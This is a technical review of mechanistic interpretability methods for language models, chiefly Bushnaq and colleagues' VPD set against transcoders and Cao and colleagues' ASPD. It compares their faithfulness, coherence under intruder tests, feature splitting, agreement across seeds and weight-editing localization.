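Bushnaq and colleagues explain the failures as a side effect of training transcoders together on the final output. For example, suppose the residual stream starts at 1, the first MLP layer adds 1, and the second adds a copy of what it reads, which is 2. The final value is 4. If the first transcoder adds only 0.8, a faithful second transcoder copies the 1.8 it reads, and the final value is 3.6. Training in error-propagating mode can remove this error by making the second transcoder multiply its input by about 1.22, so that it adds 2.2 and the final value is 4 again.

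The second transcoder no longer does what the second layer does. It compensates for an error that only the first transcoder makes, so it adds 2.44 instead of 2 when its input is the correct value of 2.

Clean-input training allows a different problem. The second transcoder reads 2 whatever the first one does, so the first could add nothing and the second could learn to add 3, and the final value would still be correct. In error-propagating mode, however, the second transcoder would read 1, which it never received in training. Clean-input training does not train transcoders to produce outputs that later transcoders can read, which may be why these PLTs had the worst scores when tested in error-propagating mode.

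PLTs trained in single-layer mode do not learn to correct or rely on other transcoders. They were the most robust of the transcoders, but their errors still added up when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted all four at once. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1, describes the same risk in a much deeper network, where small errors in each block can build up over many layers and four rounds of image refinement. Its evaluation therefore replaced all 32 MLPs and compared complete images.

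The extreme failures therefore come from joint training on the final output more than from transcoders in general. Ordinary training optimizes each PLT to match its own layer, so it does not reward a PLT for correcting the errors of others. Ordinary transcoders also degraded the model more than VPD did in the earlier comparison, but this kind of error correction does not explain that result.

### VPD's loss under different masks

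VPD's loss depends on which of the many possible masks are used. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss with all 24 matrices masked, leaving out the small remainder that the subcomponents do not capture.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 kept, others removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
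| Importance above 0.1 kept, others removed | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance used directly as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 kept, others removed | 3.02 | 8.0% |

*Pretraining compute recovered* converts a loss into a share of the original model's training. A score of 11.8% means the masked model predicts text as well as the original model did after 11.8% of its training. Near the top of the scale, a small change in loss changes the score a lot, because a model improves slowly late in training. Keeping every subcomponent raises the loss by only 0.01, which is equivalent to losing the last 18% of training.

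Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with a published GPT-4 figure of 10%, from an SAE with 16 million latents at a single layer. VPD recovered 8% to 27% on a whole model, but this is not clearly better because the two models differ enormously in size and perhaps in training efficiency.

The random masks give a lower loss than the masks that keep only the important subcomponents, partly because random masks on average leave the unimportant ones half switched on. VPD also trains directly on random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD could easily reach almost perfect scores on the stricter masks if they added those masks to the training loss. They chose not to, because a lookup table could also score well on them.

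Two of these results are hard to reconcile with the comparison of modes. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above zero in all 24 matrices raises the loss by 0.23. When the same rule applies only to the MLP matrices, the reported rise is 0.32 to 0.42, even when only one MLP layer is replaced. Masking fewer matrices should normally do less damage. The evaluations may have used different text. The errors from removing subcomponents in different matrices may also partly cancel, so that masking only some matrices does more harm than masking all of them. VPD's training is meant to prevent this cancellation.

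If so, VPD's similar scores in the three modes are less reassuring than they look. For the single-layer PLTs, replacing one layer increases the output loss much less than replacing four, as expected if each replacement adds its own error.

### A longer search for damaging masks

VPD performs much worse when an optimiser searches for harmful masks, especially when the search runs beyond 80 steps. On the 128 test passages, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

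The divergences at 160 and 320 steps are worse than uniform guessing would produce. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge from the original model by at most ln(50,277), or about 10.8. The masked model must therefore be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. After 20 steps of search, however, the text it generates still makes some sense.

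This matters most for combining explanations. Suppose VPD explains the model's output on passage $x_1$ with a set of subcomponents $S_1$ and its output on $x_2$ with another set, $S_2$. To merge the two explanations, a researcher needs the combined set to work on both passages:

$$f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1),\qquad f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_2).$$

If switching on a few subcomponents from $S_2$ can ruin the output on $x_1$, then the explanations can't be combined, even though each holds on its own. The adversarial search shows that some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents do ruin the output in this way, but it doesn't show that ordinary combinations like $S_1\cup S_2$ do.

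Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the changes people would make in practice. For example, an engineer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might switch off the subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. The model should then behave normally on other texts. A mask that took 320 steps of optimisation to find is unlikely to resemble such an edit. The test may also be stricter than necessary because it can scale down each rank-one subcomponent separately. If two subcomponents belong to one larger component, the search can remove half of that component, which no one would want to do.

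These arguments make the collapse less alarming but don't fully explain it. The search had to use the same settings for all 128 passages, so noise specific to one passage can't account for the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robust decompositions are possible and describe the search method they used during training as relatively primitive.

The test cannot be used to rank VPD against transcoders, because a transcoder trivially passes a direct version of it. An inactive latent adds zero to the output, so scaling it has no effect. VPD's inactive subcomponents can still produce large outputs that a mask has to remove, so only VPD can fail this version. Switching transcoders between modes is a closer equivalent, and they fail that test badly.

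### Is VPD's worse score the price of faithfulness?

Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's higher degradation in matched modes as an expected consequence of faithfulness. They argue that a transcoder can learn to correct a particular pattern of errors, so it will do better when that pattern is present. VPD has less freedom to make such corrections because it uses parts of the original weights and the original nonlinear functions.

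The claim that VPD could easily do better on the strict masks supports this reading. The "matched" comparison was not fully matched for VPD, because the transcoders were tested under the exact conditions of their training, while VPD was tested on a mask that its training loss doesn't specifically target. Training VPD on the strict mask would probably have narrowed or reversed the gap, but VPD might then have learned the same kind of shortcut as the transcoders.

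As a control, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second VPD decomposition without the adversarial loss and kept the other settings the same. The version with the adversarial loss did much better when the unimportant subcomponents were almost completely removed, which is close to the condition in the transcoder comparison. The adversarial loss, which is meant to enforce faithfulness, therefore improved the score. If faithfulness does worsen the score, the cause must be something else, such as the requirement to reuse the original weights.

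The corrected neurons in Gemma 3 4B consist mostly of original weights, yet they preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. Bushnaq and colleagues did not include sparse neurons in their loss comparison. Sparse neurons would be easy to test on the four-layer model, with every method trained on the final output.

VPD's stability across modes is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears. Similar scores in every mode are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, a replacement that always outputs zero has the same score in clean-input and error-propagating mode because it ignores its input. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, VPD's random masking during training includes patterns that resemble both clean-input and error-propagating replacement, so VPD was trained under conditions similar to those that were new to each transcoder in the test.

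Bushnaq and colleagues trained each transcoder in only one of the three modes. Training a transcoder on a random mixture of all three would help to separate these explanations. If its scores became stable without getting much worse in any mode, VPD's advantage would come mainly from varied training. If they became stable but rose to around 0.4, that would support the idea that robustness comes with higher loss.

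No one appears to have published a direct reply to the cost-of-faithfulness argument, but two other groups question VPD's reliance on the final output. Cao and colleagues argue that in a deep model the training signal must pass through too many later layers before it reaches the matrix being decomposed. They instead train each decomposition to reproduce the output of its own matrix. This limits how much one layer can correct another's errors, but it also makes the decomposition reproduce activity that later layers ignore. They found that adding this local objective to VPD made its subcomponents easier to interpret and less redundant.

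*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports that, in tests on single matrices, VPD with its original loss did not preserve the model's predictions well enough to compare circuits at equal cross-entropy loss, so the comparison used another variant of VPD. This failure is hard to attribute to the faithfulness requirement alone, since poor tuning on a new model could have the same effect.

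## The same four-layer model: interpretability, dictionary growth and repeat runs

A decomposition can reproduce a model's predictions even if its units are uninterpretable or would not reappear in a second training run, so Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the units themselves. They tested whether each unit is active on a coherent kind of text, whether units split into narrower ones when the decomposition is made larger, and whether runs with different random seeds produce similar units. The baseline transcoders in these tests all used BatchTopK. Bushnaq and colleagues credit Bart Bussmann, who had led the development of BatchTopK, with training them, so the baselines are unlikely to have been trained carelessly.

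### Two ways for a subcomponent to be active

A transcoder latent has one activation per token, and it is usually zero. A subcomponent has two numbers that could play this role. One is its causal importance. The other is the *subcomponent activation*,

$$a_c=\|u_c\|\,(v_c^{\top}x),$$

which measures how strongly the subcomponent responds to the matrix's input $x$. The length of $u_c$ has to be included because only the product $u_cv_c^{\top}$ matters to the model. Doubling $v_c$ and halving $u_c$ would leave the subcomponent unchanged but double $v_c^{\top}x$.

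In a model with superposition, a subcomponent often responds to interference from unrelated features, and later steps then suppress the effect. On a token where this happens, the subcomponent's activation is large but its importance is close to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues used importance for the comparison with transcoders.

Many subcomponents look coherent by this measure. In the second attention layer, one is important on the word "it", another on newlines and end-of-text markers, and a third on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Others look less coherent. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write short labels for 10,000 subcomponents. In the same layer, it labelled one as heterogeneous, without a clear pattern, and another as active on most tokens.

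### Intruder detection and the 0.1 cut-off

Bushnaq and colleagues scored the units systematically using intruder detection, with a language model as the judge. They chose intruders with a similar density of active tokens to the other examples, so the judge could not find the intruder by counting active tokens.

The paper shows the scores in a bar chart and describes only their ranking in the text. VPD did poorly when any importance above zero counted as active. Ignoring importances below 0.1 improved its score "drastically", making it competitive with PLTs and CLTs trained layer by layer and better than those trained on the final output.

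They justify the cut-off by the small change in the model's loss, which rises only from 2.94 to 2.95 when the cut-off goes from 0 to 0.1. Subcomponents with very low importances therefore contribute almost nothing to the predictions, so passages where they are faintly active give little evidence of what they do. This reasoning would not justify a much higher cut-off, since the loss reaches 3.02 at 0.5.

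This defence is reasonable, and applying the cut-off consistently would not hurt VPD elsewhere. The average of 205 active subcomponents per token includes every subcomponent above zero. Counting only those above 0.1 would make the decomposition sparser at nearly the same loss.

It is less clear that the comparison was fair to the transcoders. Paulo and Belrose found SAE latents easier to recognise from their strongest activations, so dropping weak activations would probably help transcoder latents too, although BatchTopK already removes some of them. A fairer test would raise the activation cut-off for each method until every method's loss had risen by the same small amount, and then compare the scores.

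Toy models provide some independent evidence on the cut-off. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner used 20 published decompositions of small residual MLPs, 15 from SPD and five from VPD. Mayner grouped subcomponents that tended to be important on the same inputs and compared the groups with the known mechanisms. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one, averaged 0.976 with an importance cut-off of 0.1 and 0.761 with a cut-off of 0.01.

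The lower cut-off evidently let in importances that obscured the mechanisms, although how much worse it performed varied a lot between networks. But Mayner got the best score, 0.992, by using the importances without any cut-off. Low values do little harm if they also receive little weight. An intruder test could likewise draw each subcomponent's passages in proportion to their importance, which would remove the need to choose a threshold.

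Two features of VPD may lower its intruder scores for reasons unrelated to coherence. A subcomponent can respond to its input with either sign, while a transcoder latent's activation is never negative. The labelling model described one subcomponent as positive on function words, such as "the" and "of", and negative on content words. Because importance has no sign, the judge would see both groups of passages together. Separating them by the sign of the activation might make many subcomponents easier to recognise. It would also show how many subcomponents do two unrelated jobs, a fault that Bushnaq and colleagues noticed in some decompositions.

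The other feature is frequency. The two subcomponents that let the second attention layer attend to the previous token are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Because their activating passages include nearly all text, the passages have nothing in common, and the test would treat the subcomponents as incoherent. Yet Bushnaq and colleagues understand these two better than most. They inferred what the pair does from how strongly the two interact at different distances between tokens, then confirmed it by ablation. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect.

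VPD's lead in coherence over transcoders trained on the final output is easier to interpret than its tie with layerwise transcoders, because VPD is also trained on the final output. The transcoders trained on the final output matched or beat VPD on loss in the mode they were trained in, but their latents were less coherent. The layerwise transcoders had coherent latents but degraded the model more than VPD did at equal sparsity. If one accepts the 0.1 cut-off, no transcoder in these experiments matched VPD on both output quality and coherence.

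### Why removable units discourage splitting

When a dictionary grows, training can replace one broad latent with several narrow ones. For example, separate latents for days and months might replace a single latent for dates. Sparsity training favors this because a narrow latent can replace several broad ones on the few inputs where it is active. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have a separate latent for every token in its training data, which would make it perfectly sparse but capture no general patterns.

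Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD avoids the problem in principle, because subcomponents with zero importance must be removable in any combination. A small example shows why. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers, and the training data contains only three inputs:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(0,\,1),\qquad C=(0.6,\,0.8).$$

The natural decomposition has one unit that copies the first number and one that copies the second, and input $C$ needs both. We can add a unit, $CC^{\top}$, made only for this input. This unit maps $C$ to itself because $C$ has length 1. If it is the only important unit on $C$, the number of important units there falls from two to one. A remainder of $-CC^{\top}$ keeps the sum of all the pieces equal to the original matrix.

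If VPD simply switched off everything unimportant, the invented unit would pass. But VPD also runs the model with unimportant units partly or fully on. With the remainder off and the two copying units scaled by $r_1$ and $r_2$, the output on $C$ is

$$C+r_1\,(0.6,\,0)+r_2\,(0,\,0.8).$$

When both scales are 1, the output is $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is twice what it should be. When only $r_1$ is 1, the output is $(1.2, 0.8)$, which points in the wrong direction. The invented unit also causes errors on other inputs. On $A$, it adds as much as $(0.36, 0.48)$ to an output that should be $(1, 0)$.

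Making all three units important on $C$ would not help, because their outputs add up to $2C$ and the remainder that would cancel the excess must itself be removable. Of the decompositions that pass, the original pair has the lowest penalty.

This protection is incomplete because VPD could still tailor one unit to a common input, as in the absolute-value example, if it changed the others to match. But the number of units would stay the same. In a purely linear step like this one, the removal test limits the number of units much more firmly than it determines which ones they are.

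Nonlinear functions loosen that limit. If a later neuron stays off when an unneeded unit is on, the unit does no harm and can remain separate. This is how a matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. Such units reflect a separation that the network itself makes. The argument also assumes that the removal test works. The finished decomposition fails badly when an optimiser has hundreds of steps to find harmful masks, so some invented units could have survived training.

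### How many units stay in use

To test the argument, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many subcomponents as the main decomposition, a range of 19,456 to 155,648. They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents. Sparsity and output quality also stayed about the same, so the stable count did not result from a loss in either.

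Nearly all the latents in the PLTs and CLTs were active, whether the dictionary had about 4,000 latents or about 32,000.

The VPD count is surprisingly lower than the 9,972 subcomponents reported for the main run, which counted those with an average importance above one in a million. Importance never exceeds 1, so each of these must have a nonzero importance on more than one token in a million. Counting every nonzero importance should therefore give at least about 9,972. The lower figure implies a stricter definition of active or a count over fewer matrices, perhaps only those in the MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that counts based on how often a subcomponent is active at all are sensitive to tiny, meaningless importances. They prefer to plot the average importances, which usually drop sharply between used and unused subcomponents. The flat trend matters more here than the exact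 count.

VPD's frequency penalty makes the flat trend more convincing, because the penalty rewards splitting and the extra capacity still went unused. But the count still depends on how strong the penalty is, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting the penalty too low tends to give fewer subcomponents with more mixed roles.

The earlier method, SPD, once produced something like feature splitting at a higher importance penalty. In their online announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to a mathematical bug in which a function allowed negative importances. They also report a flat count in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models and a two-layer model trained on simple stories.

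The comparison with transcoders is uneven. Even the smallest VPD run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so no run was short of capacity. A transcoder with 4,000 latents, however, may have been too small to capture all the patterns in web text. If so, some of the additional latents in the larger dictionary would capture patterns the smaller one missed. A VPD run with only 3,000 subcomponents would show whether the number VPD uses also grows with capacity until it has enough.

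The choice of transcoder may also matter. Goodfire has described CLTs and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, as promising ways to reduce feature splitting. The CLTs in this test still filled their dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test Matryoshka dictionaries, which are a more direct attempt to reduce splitting.

### Matching units between small and large runs

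A full dictionary could contain new features or fragments of old ones. To distinguish these cases, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that units write to. They used the decoder vectors for PLTs and CLTs, and the vectors $u_c$ of each MLP layer's output matrix for VPD. Two units from different runs counted as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. A unit in the small run with two or more matches in the large run is a sign of splitting.

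In the smaller PLT, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger PLT, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run that had more than one match in the largest. Bushnaq and colleagues report similar results for any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7.

The figure for PLTs is good evidence that many of the additional latents are not wholly new. It may still overstate splitting, because the test ignores when a latent is active. For example, a latent that detects opening brackets and one that detects lines of code might write in similar directions because both raise the probability of a closing bracket. Checking whether the narrow latents are active on a subset of the broad latent's tokens would distinguish splitting from this kind of overlap.

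VPD's low figure raises a different problem. A subcomponent can have two matches in another run only if it has at least one, and VPD runs don't match one another very well.

### Agreement between random seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds, using PLTs and CLTs with about 4,000 latents, of which 16 were active. They compared the runs by mean max cosine similarity, which averages each unit's similarity to its best match in another run.

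| Units compared | Training target | Mean best similarity |
|---|---|---|
| PLT latents | Each layer's output | 0.81 |
| CLT latents | Each layer's output | 0.61 |
| VPD, reading vectors $v_c$ | Final prediction | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing vectors $u_c$ | Final prediction | 0.48 |
| PLT latents | Final prediction | 0.44 |
| CLT latents | Final prediction | 0.35 |
| VPD, clustered components | Final prediction | 0.32 |
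| VPD, whole subcomponents $u_cv_c^{\top}$ | Final prediction | 0.28 |

Before training, VPD's reading and writing vectors score about 0.13 and its whole subcomponents about 0.01, so training produces agreement. The score for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two vectors. If a PLT latent scored 0.81 on both its encoder and its decoder, the product would be about 0.66, still more than twice VPD's score.

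### Does weak agreement explain the lack of splitting?

VPD's writing vectors have an average best similarity of 0.48, just below the 0.5 threshold for a match, so a typical subcomponent may have no match in a second run of the same size, let alone two matches in a larger one. The PLTs in the splitting test were trained layer by layer, which puts them in the group with the highest agreement between runs. Some of the gap between 57.0% and 2.7% must come from this difference in agreement.

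It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Suppose VPD subcomponents with at least one match had several matches as often as PLT latents do, which is at least 57% of the time. Given the overall figure of 2.7%, fewer than 5% of subcomponents would then have any match. The other 95% would have best similarities of at most 0.5, yet they would have to average at least 0.45 for the average across all subcomponents to be 0.48. Nearly all of them would therefore be just below the threshold.

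The average would also be 0.48 under a more ordinary distribution, in which 45% of subcomponents had a best similarity of about 0.9 and the rest were at the untrained level of 0.13. The 2.7% with several matches would then be 6% of those with any match. That differs from the previous result but is still far below the rate for PLTs. This calculation is rough because it applies the agreement between equal-sized runs to runs of different sizes.

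The result holds down to a threshold of 0.3, which also suggests that the gap is not purely artificial. At that threshold, many more subcomponents should have a match, and accidental matches should remain rare. But Bushnaq and colleagues describe this stability only in general terms. They could settle whether the gap is artificial by reporting how many subcomponents have at least one match, or by repeating the test on PLTs trained on the final output, whose agreement between seeds is close to VPD's. If those PLTs also had few multiple matches, the test would mostly measure how repeatable a method is.

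This objection does not apply to the count of units in use, because counting involves no matching. If VPD uses about 7,000 subcomponents at every capacity, the typical subcomponent cannot have split into several. The count is therefore stronger evidence against splitting in VPD than the geometric test, which is more useful for what it shows about transcoders.

### What agreement between runs proves

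Most of the difference in agreement between runs comes from the training target. When PLTs are trained on the final prediction instead of each layer's output, their agreement falls from 0.81 to 0.44, and for CLTs it falls from 0.61 to 0.35. VPD, which also trains on the final prediction, has slightly higher agreement than PLTs or CLTs trained that way. Matching a layer's output fixes 768 numbers for every token, but a method that matches the final prediction can vary anything inside the model that later layers ignore, so different runs can settle on different solutions.

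VPD could be given a similar constraint. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one version with an extra loss on the model's internal activations, which reduced the error on those activations from 0.41 to 0.33. They do not normally use this loss, because matching the activations perfectly would also reproduce noise from superposition that does not affect the predictions. Training this version with several seeds would show whether the loss brings VPD's agreement between runs closer to that of layerwise transcoders.

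If many subcomponents were arbitrary slices of larger mechanisms, we would expect the number of units to be stable across runs but their directions to vary. The identity layer in the toy model had this property, since it always needed two pieces but any two perpendicular directions would do. Joining subcomponents into full components should then restore the agreement between runs, but it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either arbitrary slicing is not the main cause, or the clustering does not put the slices back together. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune the clustering carefully.

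Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight seed agreement deserves. If there were a single correct decomposition, different runs of a good method should converge on it. But neural networks may train so well because they have a great many equally good solutions, and there might likewise be many optimal sets of components, all faithful to the network. The researchers think this could apply to dictionaries too, and they regard agreement as desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness.

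High agreement between runs does not prove that a method is right. Olah's transcoder memorised a repeated data point because the data and the sparsity penalty rewarded memorisation, and both would be the same in every run. Layerwise PLTs agree well across runs at one dictionary size, but their latents change when the dictionary grows, so they have not converged on a unique set of features.

Low agreement between runs is harder to dismiss than Bushnaq and colleagues suggest. On the toy models of superposition, where the right answer was known, SPD found the same answer with every seed. The language model may have many valid decompositions, but VPD's training may also be stopping at different flawed ones. VPD's weakness under a long search for harmful masks makes this a serious possibility. The two explanations have different implications for the model's behavior. If both runs are valid, removing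 the subcomponents that either run finds for closing a bracket should damage the same predictions and leave the same ones intact.

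## GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B: one weight matrix from each

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD in April 2026, they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Their evidence came from the four-layer model. Later that year, Vigouroux and Sharkey described scaling the approach to large models as costly and risky. In September, Cao and colleagues tried VPD on three open models: GPT-2 small (12 layers), Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Qwen-3-8B (36 layers, about 8 billion parameters). On the two larger models, a judge picked out the intruder among a VPD subcomponent's passages barely more often than chance. Their new method, ASPD, did far better on both.

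### Three matrices and four methods

Cao and colleagues decomposed one weight matrix from each model. The Gemma matrix takes its input from the neurons inside an MLP layer. For a given matrix, every method had the same number of units (24,576 for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the other two), 2 billion training tokens and a target of 32 active units per token.

VPD works here much as it does on a whole model, but masks subcomponents in only one matrix. Cao and colleagues suspected that a training signal from the final predictions would be of little use after passing back through many layers, so they also trained a version of VPD with a *local loss*. If the matrix maps the input $x_t$ at token $t$ to $y_t = Wx_t$, the local loss is the squared difference between $y_t$ and the output of the gated subcomponents.

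The remaining two methods, ASPD and PD Transcoder, learn what the matrix does from the local loss alone, without using the model's final predictions.

### How ASPD ties weights to activations

ASPD trains an SAE and a set of weight pieces together. The SAE works on the residual stream next to the matrix, $r_t$. Its encoder turns $r_t$ into latents, of which BatchTopK keeps 32 per token on average, and its decoder rebuilds $r_t$ from them. Each latent also has a partner among the weights, a rank-one piece $u_cv_c^{\top}$, which is on when the latent is active and off when it is not. If $z_{t,c}$ is the latent's activation, the predicted output of the matrix is

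$$\hat y_t=\sum_c \mathbf 1[z_{t,c}>0]\,(v_c^{\top}x_t)\,u_c ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The strength of the latent makes no difference here. The piece takes its own reading of the input, $v_c^{\top}x_t$, which can be positive or negative.

Apart from a small term that revives unused latents, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathrm{var}(y)}+\frac{\|r-\hat r\|^2}{\mathrm{var}(r)} .$$

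The first term trains the pieces to approximate the matrix, and the second trains the latents to reconstruct the residual stream. Dividing by the variance puts both errors on the same scale in every model. The loss combines the two terms because many sets of pieces can approximate a matrix equally well, and the activations can help to choose among them. In the seventh layer of GPT-2, for example, one piece of the MLP input matrix is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. It feeds most strongly into a piece of the output matrix that is active on news in general.

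Cao and colleagues call ASPD a parameter decomposition, but its loss, like a transcoder's, does not require the pieces to add up to $W$, a property called parameter faithfulness.

### A transcoder on one matrix, step by step

Transcoders usually imitate a whole MLP layer. On a single matrix, the target is simply $y=Wx$. Let $e_c$ be the encoder vector of latent $c$ and $d_c$ its decoder vector, and leave out the biases. The latent's activation $z_c$ equals $e_c^{\top}x$ if this is positive and the sparsity function keeps it. Otherwise it is zero. The transcoder's output is

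$$\hat y=\sum_c z_c\,d_c .$$

Now define a gate $g_c$ that is 1 when the latent is active and 0 when it is not. Then $z_c=g_c\,(e_c^{\top}x)$ in both cases, and substituting this into the sum gives

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(e_c^{\top}x)\,d_c .$$

This is the formula for gated VPD subcomponents, with $v_c=e_c$ and $u_c=d_c$. Each latent is now a rank-one matrix $d_ce_c^{\top}$ of the same shape as $W$, so a researcher can subtract it from $W$ or compare it with other pieces. This would not work for a transcoder of a whole MLP layer, because that layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Cao and colleagues call the single-matrix version *PD Transcoder*.

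The vector $e_c$ now both determines whether the unit is active and measures how strongly it responds, so a unit with a large positive reading is on and one with a negative reading is always off. VPD computes its gates with a separate network, which can switch off a subcomponent that isn't needed for the final prediction, even if its reading is large. ASPD also separates gates from readings, computing the gates from the residual stream and the readings from the matrix's own input.

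Because a single matrix is linear, PD Transcoder is also very close to an ordinary SAE. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the matrix's input as $\hat x=\sum_c z_cd_c$. Multiplying both sides by $W$ gives

$$W\hat x=\sum_c z_c\,(Wd_c),$$

which has the form of a PD Transcoder with decoder vectors $Wd_c$ and an error of $W(x-\hat x)$. Any good dictionary for the input thus provides a fairly good imitation of the matrix. The units can be a list of the features that pass through the matrix, even if they reveal little about what the matrix does to them.

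### Intruder detection and overlap

For the intruder test, Cao and colleagues sampled 200 units per method and ran ten trials on each. Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. Each intruder passage came from a different unit that was active about as often. A unit counted as active whenever its gate was above zero.

They also measured how much the units duplicate one another. The *overlap* of two units is the number of distinct tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. If two units are each active on 100 distinct tokens and share 61 of them, their overlap is 61/139, or 0.44. The table gives the average over pairs from a sample of 500 units, leaving out very rare and very common ones.

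| Method | GPT-2 intruder | GPT-2 overlap | Gemma intruder | Gemma overlap | Qwen intruder | Qwen overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The intruder scores have margins of 0.02 to 0.04, and guessing gives 0.20. VPD's units score above chance on GPT-2 but are indistinguishable from chance on Gemma. The local loss raises the score slightly on every model. It reduces overlap on Gemma but increases it on Qwen.

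VPD's high overlap and low intruder score on Gemma are probably related. High overlap can lower the intruder score by itself, because even a perfect judge will struggle to pick the odd passage out when a unit is active on much the same tokens as the unit that supplies the intruder.

ASPD and PD Transcoder score about the same on Qwen, but ASPD scores more than twice as high on Gemma. Cao and colleagues attribute this gap to where each method's gates get their information. PD Transcoder's gates use the matrix's input, which in Gemma comes from the middle of an MLP layer. The researchers suspect that this input contains much less information than the residual stream, which leaves most units active on only a few unrelated tokens. If they are right, the gap depends on the matrix's position rather than the model's size, and a transcoder might well do better on Gemma's residual stream.

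ASPD's high intruder scores are good evidence that its latents are coherent, but they don't test the weight pieces. An intruder test is based only on when a unit is active, and in ASPD that depends entirely on an SAE encoder for the residual stream. When Cao and colleagues later decomposed all of GPT-2, they used one set of gates for the query, key and value matrices of each layer. Unit 1178 in one early layer is therefore active on "John" in all three matrices, and its three pieces would get the same intruder score even though they contain different weights.

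### Matching each unit with an independent SAE feature

The other two tests do involve the weights, because they measure what the units write. For both tests, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and used that SAE's features as a reference.

The matching test paired each unit with the SAE feature that it affects most, as estimated from the unit's write direction and typical strength. The judge compared nine passages that activate the unit with nine that activate the feature, and gave 3 points for similar, 2 for maybe and 1 for different. The margin is the average score minus the average for random pairs, which matters because vague passages can look similar to almost anything. The largest possible margin is 2.

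| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

ASPD and PD Transcoder are tied on all three models, given uncertainties of 0.10 to 0.17. The tie is surprising on Gemma, where ASPD's units are much more coherent than PD Transcoder's. The effects of ASPD's units match their meanings no better, so most of ASPD's advantage there disappears once the test includes the weights. Both methods still clearly beat VPD on GPT-2 and Qwen.

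### Deleting pieces from the weights

For the editing test, Cao and colleagues chose a target feature of the same SAE, found the 1 to 50 units with the strongest estimated effect on it, and deleted them from the real matrix:

$$W'=W-\sum_{c\in S}u_cv_c^{\top}.$$

They then ran the edited model on a million tokens and measured how much each SAE feature changed on tokens where the target was active. The *localization* score is the target's share of the total change. They divided that score by the score for deleting the same number of random units, so a ratio of 1 means the chosen units were no better than random ones. The table gives the averages for edits with one target.

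| Method | GPT-2 share | GPT-2 ratio | Gemma share | Gemma ratio | Qwen share | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 4.0% | 3.1 | 1.3% | 2.7 | 5.3% | 6.7 |
| PD Transcoder | 4.9% | 3.0 | 1.2% | 4.3 | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| VPD | 1.7% | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.9 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.7% | 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.7 | 2.1% | 1.1 |

With up to 50 targets edited at once, ASPD's ratio on Qwen rose to 11.1, compared with 2.0 for PD Transcoder and 0.8 for VPD.

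These ratios exaggerate ASPD's lead. On Qwen, ASPD and PD Transcoder put almost the same share of the change on the target, 5.3% and 5.0%. Dividing each share by its ratio gives the share for random deletions, about 0.8% for ASPD and 2.0% for PD Transcoder. ASPD's ratio is higher mainly because its random deletions put less of the change on the target. ASPD's share is also only about 2.7 times VPD's, while its ratio is seven times VPD's.

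The shares are also small in absolute terms. The SAE has about 32 active features per token, so a change spread evenly over them would put roughly 3% on the target. ASPD and PD Transcoder slightly exceed this share on GPT-2 and Qwen, but no method reaches it on Gemma. In every case, at least 94% of the change falls on features that the edit was meant to leave unchanged.

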